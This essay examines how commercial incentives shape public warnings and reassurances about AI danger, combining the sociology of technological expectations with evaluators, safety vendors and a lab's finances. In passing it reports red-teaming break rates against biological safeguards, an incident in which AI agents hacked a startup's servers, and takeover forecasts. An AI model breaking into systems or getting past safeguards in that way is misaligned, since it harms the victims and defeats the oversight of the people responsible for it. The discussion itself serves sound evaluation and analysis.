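# Commercial incentives and public claims about AI danger: how to judge them and how to make them

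## Who warns the public about AI, and what they claim

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are about as old as the field. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. Less than ten years later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Neither man ran a company that sold such machines, but many of the people who issue warnings today do, or work for organisations whose income depends in some way on how dangerous the public believes AI to be.

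A danger claim is a public statement that an AI system, or AI in general, can or will cause serious harm. Claims that a system is safe or that the fears are overblown need the same scrutiny, because people can profit from reassuring the public as well as from alarming it. Anyone judging either kind of claim first has to establish who is making it and exactly what they are asserting.

### The speakers

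Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They warn the public about the technology they sell. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. The labs also reassure the public. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes its reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release.

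Evaluators test AI models, or a lab's safety practices, and report what they find. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

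Safety vendors sell testing, monitoring or protection against harm from AI. One of them, Gray Swan, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a running record of how models behave on its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, and a bad score is in effect a claim that another company's product is dangerous.

Nonprofits campaign, do research, or both, and they differ sharply over which harms matter. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifesto-style texts from two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international agreement to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised communities and on their right to refuse harmful systems.

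Sceptics call the warnings exaggerated. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a moderate sceptic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI is doing harm now and carries many real risks, and rejects only the predictions of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto Oldenburg and Papyshev also studied, treats caution as the enemy and dismisses critics of technology as "Luddites".

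Some speakers belong to more than one of these groups, or to none. In 2023 a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and then warned the public on social media, speaks for no organisation. Commentators often divide speakers into those who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out whole groups, among them security professionals, open-source developers and venture investors. Sorting speakers by occupation avoids some of these problems, because a person's job is easier to establish than their outlook.

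### How people test a model

Claims about a particular model usually rest on tests, and three terms come up constantly.

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model's abilities, vulnerabilities or possible effects, before or after its release. The most common form is a benchmark, in which the tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts, scores every answer by the same rule, and reports the share that failed. AdvBench, a well-known list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

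Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The attackers adapt as they go rather than working through a fixed list. For example, they might try one phrasing after another until the model gives weapons advice that it normally refuses. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

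*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts red teaming among the pillars of AI risk assessment but concedes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a red-team exercise typically ends as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that the testers rarely ask what a determined person could have found with an ordinary web search. An uplift study is meant to fill that gap by comparing how well people do a task with the AI and without it, say with internet access alone, and counting only the difference as the model's contribution.

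A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report a lab issues with a model, describing the model's capabilities, its limits and the test results behind both. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, including an analysis by a psychologist. System cards are still not easy to check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes their red-team summaries as terse, with too little detail on method for an outsider to repeat the work, and Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, notes that the evidence most critical to the release decision can remain unpublished. A system card is best read as a company's account of its own product, which is often detailed and frank but includes only what the company chose to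 publish.

### The claims

"AI is dangerous" can mean at least five things, and the evidence that would settle one of them may be useless for another.

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do something. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an often-repeated example. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had failed to show that the models were harmless, which is a weaker finding than showing that novices get further with the model than without it. A good uplift study could support the stronger claim, and so could a demonstration that other testers can reproduce.

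Refuting a capability claim is harder, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much harder. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, runs 520 prompts and sees no harmful answer at all. The worse model would produce that clean sheet about 59% of the time and the better one about 77% of the time. The ratio between the two is what matters:

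[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

A tester who began at even odds should therefore still put about 44% on the worse model. The test has taught almost nothing. But if the two candidate rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean sheet cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold, and the probability of the worse model falls to about 7%. So a lab can fairly cite a clean benchmark against common failures. Against very rare ones, which may include the catastrophic ones, no benchmark of practical size gives much comfort. A harmful output that testers can reproduce all but settles whether the model is capable of producing it, however rarely it does so. (Kaur's sums assume that the prompts are roughly independent and resemble real use, and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.)

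An incident claim is that something has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including one still unreleased, had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. People can check a claim like this through computer logs, the victim's account and an outside inquiry, and METR published a brief investigation of how the AI agents behaved. People then tend to argue about what the incident means. Veiga reports that some observers objected that people had disabled some of the guardrails, but still connects the episode with the much larger fear that a far more capable AI could do irreversible damage or subjugate humanity. Confirming the break-in does not establish that this larger fear is well founded.

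Forecasts are the hardest claims to test. On September 12, 2026, as Veiga reports, Amodei warned that unless companies put more work into safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm might manage to seize the internet within six to twelve months. That sets a window of March to September 2027, but the warning is hedged and conditional, so if nothing happens, Amodei could reasonably answer that the safeguards worked. Coxon forecasts a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will barely favour a sceptic over Coxon, because Coxon's forecast made survival 90% likely and the sceptic thought it nearly certain. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check. Readers today can check the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions and the steps of the argument. They have no agreed estimate to compare the number with; Bengio and colleagues,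 as Veiga quotes them, call the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

A product claim is a claim that a safeguard stops some harm. For example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had put stronger safeguards into its latest models to restrict biological research that could be used to make weapons. The natural test is to attack the safeguard and publish how often it fails. One reproduced break refutes "our safeguard stops this" but not "our safeguard makes this harder", which has to be judged by the failure rate. Gray Swan put the chance of breaking the biological safeguards within a single attempt at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times against the 2.9% safeguard would have about an even chance of getting through. The break rate doesn't measure whether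 the answer obtained would help someone make a weapon, which depends on the model's capabilities.

A policy claim is that governments or companies should restrict AI in a particular way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. Evidence can help answer whether a pause would lower the risk, whether anyone could enforce it, and which firms it would help. The rest depends on priorities, which no benchmark can settle. According to Bristow and colleagues, some of the letter's fiercest critics were themselves researchers working to reduce the risks of AI, who thought the signatories were giving speculative dangers attention that present harms deserved. A person can accept a warning about AI and still reject the policy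 proposed with it.

Speakers rarely separate these claims. Amodei's September statement combined a forecast, an assumption about what AI agents can do and a plan for companies and governments, and good evidence for one does little to support the others. Claims also become stronger when others repeat them. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. By the afternoon of the same day, Scripps News wrote in the summary at the top of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly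 as a year before, without mentioning well-defined tasks. Checking the original helps only partly here, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Truth, belief and profit

A claim that AI is dangerous raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker profits from making it. In much of the public argument about AI, people answer one of these questions and assume they have answered another.

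Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Such statements are good evidence of what these people believe but much weaker evidence that the number is right, since sincere and clever people have been wrong about the future before. Their views still count for something. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be a mistake to dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence as the talk of charlatans, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously, including pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

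The opposite error is to conclude that a warning is false because the people giving it profit from it. The summary of Messer's (2026) commentary *The death of humanity* reads, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something," and the commentary assures readers that the catastrophe is not coming. That may be true, but the sellers' motives cannot show it. Firms that sell smoke alarms gain from the fear of fire, but house fires are real. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that the risks can be real and the warnings still be part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not". Bristow and colleagues list ways in which talk of extinction serves technology companies, including publicity and recruitment, and report that some critics want this acknowledged whether or not the fear is justified.

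Marcus is unusual in giving a clear answer to all three questions. Marcus thinks that people at some of the labs believe the extinction story, that the story is wrong, and that a decade of telling it has made the labs richer and more powerful. A reader could reject any one of those answers and keep the other two, because each needs its own evidence. Private remarks and decisions that involve sacrifice are imperfect evidence of what a speaker believes, while accounts and contracts show what the speaker earns. Marcus's third answer also depends on how investors react when told that a technology could end the world, which no test of an AI model will reveal.

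## How promises and warnings attract money and support

Marcus's claim that frightening stories enriched the labs depends on how people respond to talk about the future. Sociologists have studied this since the 1990s in a field called the sociology of expectations, mostly through cases in biotechnology, electronics and business software. They define an expectation as a public statement about a technology's future that other people act on now. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe their approach as a shift from looking into the future to "looking at the future". They ask who gives money, joins in or changes plans because of a forecast, and leave aside whether it will come true. A statement is performative if it helps bring about or change what it describes. These sociologists have mostly studied hopeful statements.

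### From promise to obligation

The basic account comes from Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), whose central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Arie Rip, who supervised the thesis, developed the idea further with van Lente. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) plainly summarizes the cycle they described.

A bid for money and support begins when someone describes a future in which a new technology solves a large problem. The description is usually vague and often too optimistic. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) quotes Frank Geels and Wim Smit, who argue that promoters set their first promises high to attract sponsors, get the technology onto technical and political agendas, and win some protection for it while it is immature, not because they are ignorant. A team that promised a modest improvement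 would be competing for the same money as teams that promised a revolution. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019, and many said they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds.

Van Lente's maxim is that "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". The standard example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that the complexity and processing power of microchips would keep growing geometrically. Manufacturers believed him and paid for the research that made chips smaller, and every firm that did so gave its rivals a reason to keep up. Van Lente calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Pollock and Williams think the phrase is misleading because it suggests that any forecast would come true if enough trusted people repeated it.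 Moore's prediction also depended on the smaller chips working.

Support gives the technology what these writers call a protected space, a period in which its developers have money and credibility but no results yet. They use the time to break the grand vision into specific functions and projects. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown 2003) describes a network of mutual obligations among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators, who must all play their parts for the story to succeed. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard 2021) adds that a technology can come to look necessary in this way. The original promise becomes an obligation, and the developers must show something for the money. According to Audétat, the result can fall far short of the promise as long as it persuades the funders to pay for another round.

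A study by Ulrike Felt, retold by Audétat, suggests that the need for money can make promises bigger. In 1986 researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich made an important discovery in superconductivity, and Felt compared how the press in four countries covered the field from 1987 to 1989. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers kept largely to the technical details, while American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan. Felt's explanation is that this branch of physics was short of money, and that American universities knew they needed public support and could use publicity as bargaining power. The physics was the same in all four countries, so it cannot explain the difference in coverage. But the countries differ in many ways besides research funding, so the comparison is only suggestive.

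The cycle often fails to run its course. Audétat describes technologies that produced results but lost their backing because venture capitalists found them dull or because they threatened established interests. Others kept their funding for years without the promised breakthrough. Hardly anyone answers for a broken promise unless there was fraud, as at the blood-testing company Theranos. When support does collapse, it tends to collapse suddenly. Brown reports van Lente's explanation that as private doubts grow, promoters have to sound more confident in public to hold their backers, until they can no longer keep it up. If that is right, a company's growing public confidence is poor evidence that its technical problems are shrinking.

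### Doubt close to the work, certainty further off

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into human patients, seemed close in the early 1990s. Researchers had found ways to mark animal tissue with genetic features of the human immune system, and one British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. About ten years later, Brown and Michael studied what had become of these hopes. They used documents covering two decades or more, focus groups with members of the public, and in-depth interviews with people from research, industry, policy and surgery.

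Nearly all the interviewees described early promise followed by disappointment, but they explained it differently. A regulator remembered thinking that once doctors had overcome hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ, "it would all be plain sailing". A commercial researcher said that other immune barriers had appeared after that one. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising unrealistic expectations. Another researcher pointed to the drug companies, which had seen a huge market for medicines that suppress rejection and invested heavily.

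They disagreed about whether stem cells, the next great hope, would go the same way. The kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells raised no such obstacle. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls" and said that people hyped new fields because they wanted money.

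Brown and Michael explain the split with an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie found that how much people doubt a piece of knowledge depends on how far they are from producing it. The producers doubt it because they know how messy the laboratory work was. Outsiders who oppose it or back a rival doubt it too, often for moral, political or economic reasons. The users in between, who rely on it but didn't produce it, are the most confident. On a graph of doubt against distance, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. The surgeon had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation and had learned to doubt it, but was only a prospective user of stem cells. The trough also changes over time, and fewer people remained confident in xenotransplantation as its problems came out.

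Scientists who raise money seem to be exceptions to the certainty trough, since they are close to the work and yet sound certain. Brown and Michael reply that such a person is both a researcher who knows the doubts and an entrepreneur who, as a user of that knowledge, draws on it to attract investment. One person can switch between these roles and their ways of speaking without feeling any contradiction. So a laboratory head who hedges in a technical report and sounds certain to investors need not be lying in either place. But this reply makes the certainty trough hard to refute, because its defenders can reclassify any awkwardly confident scientist as an entrepreneur. The evidence is also limited. Brown and Michael call their interviews a small snapshot, and the interviewees were recalling their old hopes after those hopes had failed.

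Even so, the pattern is easy to recognise in claims about AI danger. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, applied only to well-defined tasks, but a news summary left out that restriction. Galanos found something similar in the debate of the late 2010s, when few AI specialists took part and prominent people with no technical background presented AI as either the answer to everything or the end of humanity. That no longer describes the debate, now that Coxon and Hubinger have warned the public from experience inside a frontier lab. Their position doesn't make them pessimists by profession, however. The trough concerns certainty, and a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is expressing a great deal of doubt, unlike someone who is sure that the catastrophe is coming or sure that it isn't.

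Brown and Michael argue that the harm from misplaced confidence usually falls on other people. Entrepreneurs gain as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and policymakers are left to deal with the failure. Brown and Michael see few limits on exaggeration in such a market. Brown reports that the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, a British xenotransplantation company, almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

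Brown and Michael also warn against a circular argument that their interviewees used. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high hopes by its youth. Someone who reasons this way about AI will predict disappointment from the excitement alone.

### Firms that sell assessments of the future

The promises discussed so far came from the people developing the technology. Pollock and Williams studied Gartner, a company that develops none of the technology it assesses. Gartner sells research on information technology to organisations deciding what to buy, and this research brought in about 80% of its revenue at the time of the study. Pollock and Williams call such a firm a promissory organisation, an intermediary that routinely produces claims about the future and, by selling them, helps to shape the market it describes.

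They saw this at an English local council, where one of them observed a software purchase for almost a year. The council favoured a little-known supplier and asked Gartner about it. Nobody Gartner's analysts consulted in Britain or the United States had heard of the company, and Gartner advised that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier answered that Gartner had no category for its kind of product. Another Gartner analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the company being unknown. By then some of the buying team had turned against the supplier, and the council soon dropped it. Gartner had found no fault with the software, and the supplier's trouble was that it did not fit the categories Gartner used for the market.

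Gartner's best-known product, a chart called the Magic Quadrant, ranks suppliers on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute" and sorts them into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players. The evidence comes partly from conversations. Pollock and Williams watched an analyst at a conference collect complaints about one supplier from its customers and argue over them with another customer. Suppliers who did badly accused Gartner of bias, and a manager at one of them believed that disproving every sentence of an analyst's comments had only made the analyst more negative. Gartner defended the rankings by pointing to its procedures. One senior analyst said that a report needed at least two peer reviews and took 42 days to publish, and that a controversial one might go through 16 or 17 reviewers. Buyers use the chart and suppliers lose business because of it, so both have reason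 to contest it, and Gartner has reason to make sure it can defend it.

Gartner faced much less trouble over its longer-term forecasts. At a conference of more than 200 practitioners, an analyst showed old slides and invited the audience to judge them. One, from 1996, predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands to say that it had come true. Another predicted that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have a dramatic impact, and the audience laughed at the name alone. The analyst cheerfully admitted the misses, found some truth in each prediction and carried on. Pollock and Williams saw no sign that any of this hurt Gartner's reputation.

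From cases like these they conclude that claims differ in how far anyone can hold the speaker accountable. A short-term assessment of named products faces scrutiny and perhaps sanctions. A distant prediction may lie so far off, and depend on so many uncertainties, that nobody can fairly blame its author when it fails. Their own conference scene points to a further reason. The forecast for 2001 gave a date and a number, and the audience easily saw that it was wrong, but nobody in the room had lost a contract over it, so nobody had a reason to complain. Readers of a warning about AI can therefore ask when it could be shown to be false, who would be worse off if it were, and whether those people could do anything about it.

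AI evaluators and safety vendors resemble Gartner in some ways. They stand between the companies that make a technology and the people who must decide whether to trust it, and they regularly publish judgments. Gray Swan's tracker compares named products much as Gartner's Magic Quadrant does. The choice of categories matters here too, because a set of 17 benchmarks covers only the failures that someone thought to write a benchmark for, and readers may assume that a hazard with no benchmark doesn't exist.

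A place on the Magic Quadrant depends partly on an analyst's opinion of a supplier's future, whereas a break rate measures how often attacks on an existing model succeeded. Another tester with access to the same model can repeat the attacks. Test results are therefore among the more accountable claims, although METR's broader judgments about risk rest partly on company evidence that the public cannot see. But a safety vendor sells testing or protection against the failures it reports, while Gartner did not sell the software it ranked. Safety scores also may not influence buyers as Gartner's opinions did. Even for Gartner, Pollock and Williams's direct evidence of a lost sale is limited to one council that dropped one supplier.

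### When the future is a bad one

A theory built on promises might also cover warnings, and several of the sociologists allow for this. A prediction of a bad future can attract researchers who want to prevent it, officials who want to prepare for it, and firms with a remedy to sell. Pollock and Williams cite work by James Stewart showing that technology suppliers sometimes spread fear and doubt about the future to hold back a competing product. Brown thinks that risk and opportunity inflate one another, since people who hear that a technology can do almost anything will also imagine what it could do wrong. Audétat argues that a promise gains force from its popularity, which can reflect concern as well as enthusiasm.

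Two of Audétat's examples are far older than the theory. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a talk predicting pregnancy outside the body and the genetic modification of people. Aldous Huxley mocked these promises in *Brave New World*, and according to Audétat, the satire made Haldane's talk famous. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs cause mass destruction. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933 while fleeing Germany. It encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that an atomic bomb had to be developed before the Nazis had one, so a picture of catastrophe became part of the case for building the weapon.

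Warnings differ from promises at the last step of the sequence. Promoters who promise pig hearts are eventually expected to deliver them, but people who warn of a disaster have no such product to show their backers, because if they succeed, the disaster doesn't happen. Pollock and Williams summarise a distinction from MacKenzie's later work on financial markets between theories that make the world more like their description and theories that make it less so, an effect MacKenzie calls counter-performativity. Promoters hope for the first effect, while people who warn in good faith hope for the second, even though it will make their warning look like a mistake. Anyone funding work against a danger therefore has to judge that work by intermediate results, such as a flaw found in testing or a safeguard that holds under attack.

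Some warnings don't threaten the company that sells the technology. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Suppose a company advertises that its app can steer people's choices, and a critic warns the public that it does. If neither has checked whether the app works, the critic has just repeated the advertisement as a warning. The term applies only if the original claim was inflated. A critic who tested the app and found that it worked as advertised would be giving the public useful information.

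Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protest against "AI" ends up amplifying the hype. They say the term has no single clear referent, since it covers methods, products, data centres and imagined future systems. Protesters who attack "AI" treat all of this as one autonomous agent, as the companies like to portray it. Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic, a sociological term for public outrage at a supposed threat that is far out of proportion to the actual harm. In the classic cases, authorities denounce a marginal group, but they argue that in this one the companies' own executives, chief scientists and investors lead the alarm, and that saying a product could destroy civilisation makes it seem powerful and so raises its market value.

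Their point about language is sound whatever one thinks of the danger, because evidence about one system may not apply to another. But calling the fear a "moral panic" assumes that the danger is smaller than people believe, since the fear in a moral panic is by definition out of proportion. The claim that industry leads the alarm also fits poorly with their own introduction, which mentions warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Whether companies warn in order to sell is a question about motive and needs separate evidence.

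*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. Ordinary hype fades quickly because people soon see what a product can do. The paper defines deep hype as a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time in the future. Almost nobody can verify such a promise now, so the money and attention keep coming. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself (what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money), and five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The paper treats warnings of extinction as "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for imagined threats that crowd out present problems. It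 argues that promises of salvation and warnings of apocalypse both make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, and present the heads of the labs as its natural guardians.

The argument explains why a vague claim can outlast many deadlines, but it explains investment less well. Belsunces Gonçalves cites OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which raised up to $40 billion, as a sign of what vague promises can bring in. Yet *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that open-ended promises were powerful in policy debates but bad for investment. Companies held back from concrete projects because nobody had spelled out what customers would want. So vagueness alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's funding. OpenAI also had a widely used product, and Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that the visible progress of existing systems makes AGI more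 credible.

Some of the story can be checked. The paper quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and Demis Hassabis, who in 2025 said that it would begin to happen in 2030. These dates are close. It will be difficult to agree on what counts as AGI, but a forecaster could remove much of that difficulty by naming a test in advance. Hassabis also mentioned colonising the galaxy, which is a better example of a promise that nobody now alive can check.

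Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, analyzes how two essays from autumn 2024 describe such futures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words), and Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Both promise enormous benefits. Barkett finds four moves in each essay. The writer says he is not making prophecies, but then makes them. He presents AGI as the next stage of history, which obscures the investment decisions behind it. He admits risks but immediately explains why people will overcome them. Finally, he never advertises his company directly, but he describes a future that only companies like his could deliver.

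In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had until then said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that talk about benefits can come across as propagandists. If audiences do react like that, a warning from a lab may win more trust than a promise from the same lab, though Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers responded. Barkett also offers a useful test of whether an admission is serious, which is whether it narrows any of the claims that follow. The test works equally well on claims about danger. A speaker who admits great uncertainty in the first paragraph but makes an unqualified prediction in the last fails it.

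Barkett's fourth finding is harder to accept. Altman and Amodei say almost nothing about their own companies, and Barkett reads this silence as a subtle way of making the companies seem indispensable. A critic would have called praise self-promotion too, so it is hard to imagine an essay that would count against this reading. Barkett also concedes that the finding lacks a comparison case, because no other firm is in quite the same position as these two.

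### Whether the claim is true

Barkett explicitly sets accuracy aside and never argues that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI. Research on how claims attract support has to do this to be consistent, because true and false claims attract it in the same way. People put money behind Moore's forecast because they believed it, and they did the same with the forecast of clinical trials with pig organs in 1996. Someone who looked only at who funded each forecast and why could not have told which would come true.

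Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and writes that AGI is a fiction because it is "not technically feasible". Elsewhere the paper treats feasibility as an open controversy and notes that some researchers think existing language models already qualify. If nobody can currently verify the promise of AGI, they can't verify its failure either. The paper tries to explain why people believe an exaggeration, but it adopts the judgment that AGI is exaggerated from AGI's critics, much as criti-hype adopts its fears from the people selling the technology.

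Sceptical statements also influence the outcomes they describe. Brown and Michael point out that when the Roslin researcher predicted trouble for stem cells, the prediction helped to hold the field back by discouraging the allies it needed. People who dismiss a danger as hype are likewise trying to move attention and money, as are those who announce it. Brown and Michael admit that this applies to them too, since their own model is an innovation whose prospects they have to promote.

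Two of the apparent failures in the classic studies have since had some success. Western Governors University, whose name drew the laugh at the conference and which Pollock and Williams describe as largely a failure, now has well over 100,000 students. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a living patient, who survived for about two months, and transplants of pig kidneys followed. The company that expected trials in 1996 was still wrong. The people who told Brown and Michael that xenotransplantation had failed were right about the previous ten years, but their disappointment was no better a guide to the next twenty than the earlier enthusiasm had been.

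## Trace what the speaker gains and loses

A forecast about AI may take decades to test, but a reader can look into the forecaster's interests immediately. The first check on a danger claim is therefore to list what the speaker gains and loses by making it. Investors, customers, regulators, recruits and donors can all reward or punish a speaker, though few speakers depend on all five.

The account should include only the gains and losses that the claim causes. For Anthropic, the financial effect of its warnings is the difference between what it earns now and what it would earn if it kept quiet or told everyone not to worry. Its whole revenue shouldn't be counted as a gain, because most of its customers would presumably buy a good coding assistant from a company that never mentioned extinction. Nobody can calculate the difference exactly, so it helps to mark each entry as documented, estimated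 or guessed. The table lists the entries to look for, with a column for reassurance because most speakers could profit from that too.

| Speaker | What a warning can earn | What a warning can cost | What reassurance can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Investors who read danger as power; customers who want a careful supplier; sales of restricted models; recruits who care about safety; a say in new rules | Delayed releases; lost customers; hostile officials; rules that bind the lab itself | Faster releases; calmer customers and investors; lighter regulation |
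| Evaluator | Demand for tests; grants; the attention of governments | Access to models and company staff | Good relations with the labs |
| Safety vendor | Sales of testing and protection | Business from the labs it criticises; trust, if the danger proves small | Sales, if the message is that its own product works |
| Nonprofit | Donations; members; influence over legislation | Donors who own lab shares; access to labs | Grants and partnerships from AI companies |
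| Sceptic | Readers, for warnings about present harms | Value of any AI investments | A higher value for those investments; lighter regulation; readers tired of alarm |
| Employee or former employee | Public attention; a career in policy or campaigning | Salary, shares and friendships | Promotion; a higher price for the shares |

### What a lab gains

Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The share sale was the largest on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

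At that valuation, a 1% change in the price investors will pay is worth $15 billion. A reputation for building powerful and dangerous technology, or for handling it carefully, would be worth billions even if it moved the price only slightly. But nobody has shown that either reputation moved the price at all. Revenue had also grown twelvefold in a year, which gave investors a simpler reason to buy.

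The evidence about recruits is slightly better. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judged that a good reputation for safety would probably help a company attract customers and the best staff. They cited surveys in which most people said they were concerned about AI, but this doesn't establish that people choose a chatbot or an employer on that basis. The claim about staff at least fits Anthropic, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community.

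Delaney and colleagues also sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, looked for better ways to use human feedback in training, a line of work that also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Only one paper set out to build a simple demonstration of deception or similar behaviour in a model. So if the labs wanted frightening research in those years, they published very little of it. (The count covers papers only, and executives can frighten people perfectly well in speeches.)

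The same decision can bring a speaker both gains and losses. Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos and let selected organisations use it first. Amodei lists the delay among the things the company did for safety at a commercial cost, and a lab does lose sales while it withholds a finished model. But a model that only a few may use also attracts press coverage and can command a high price. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger without knowing both the actual sales and what sales would have been without the delay.

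Influence over rules is even harder to value. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Amodei says that the company played a key role in SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans, and that it argued for a stronger version when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points instead to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists both men's examples and doubts that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

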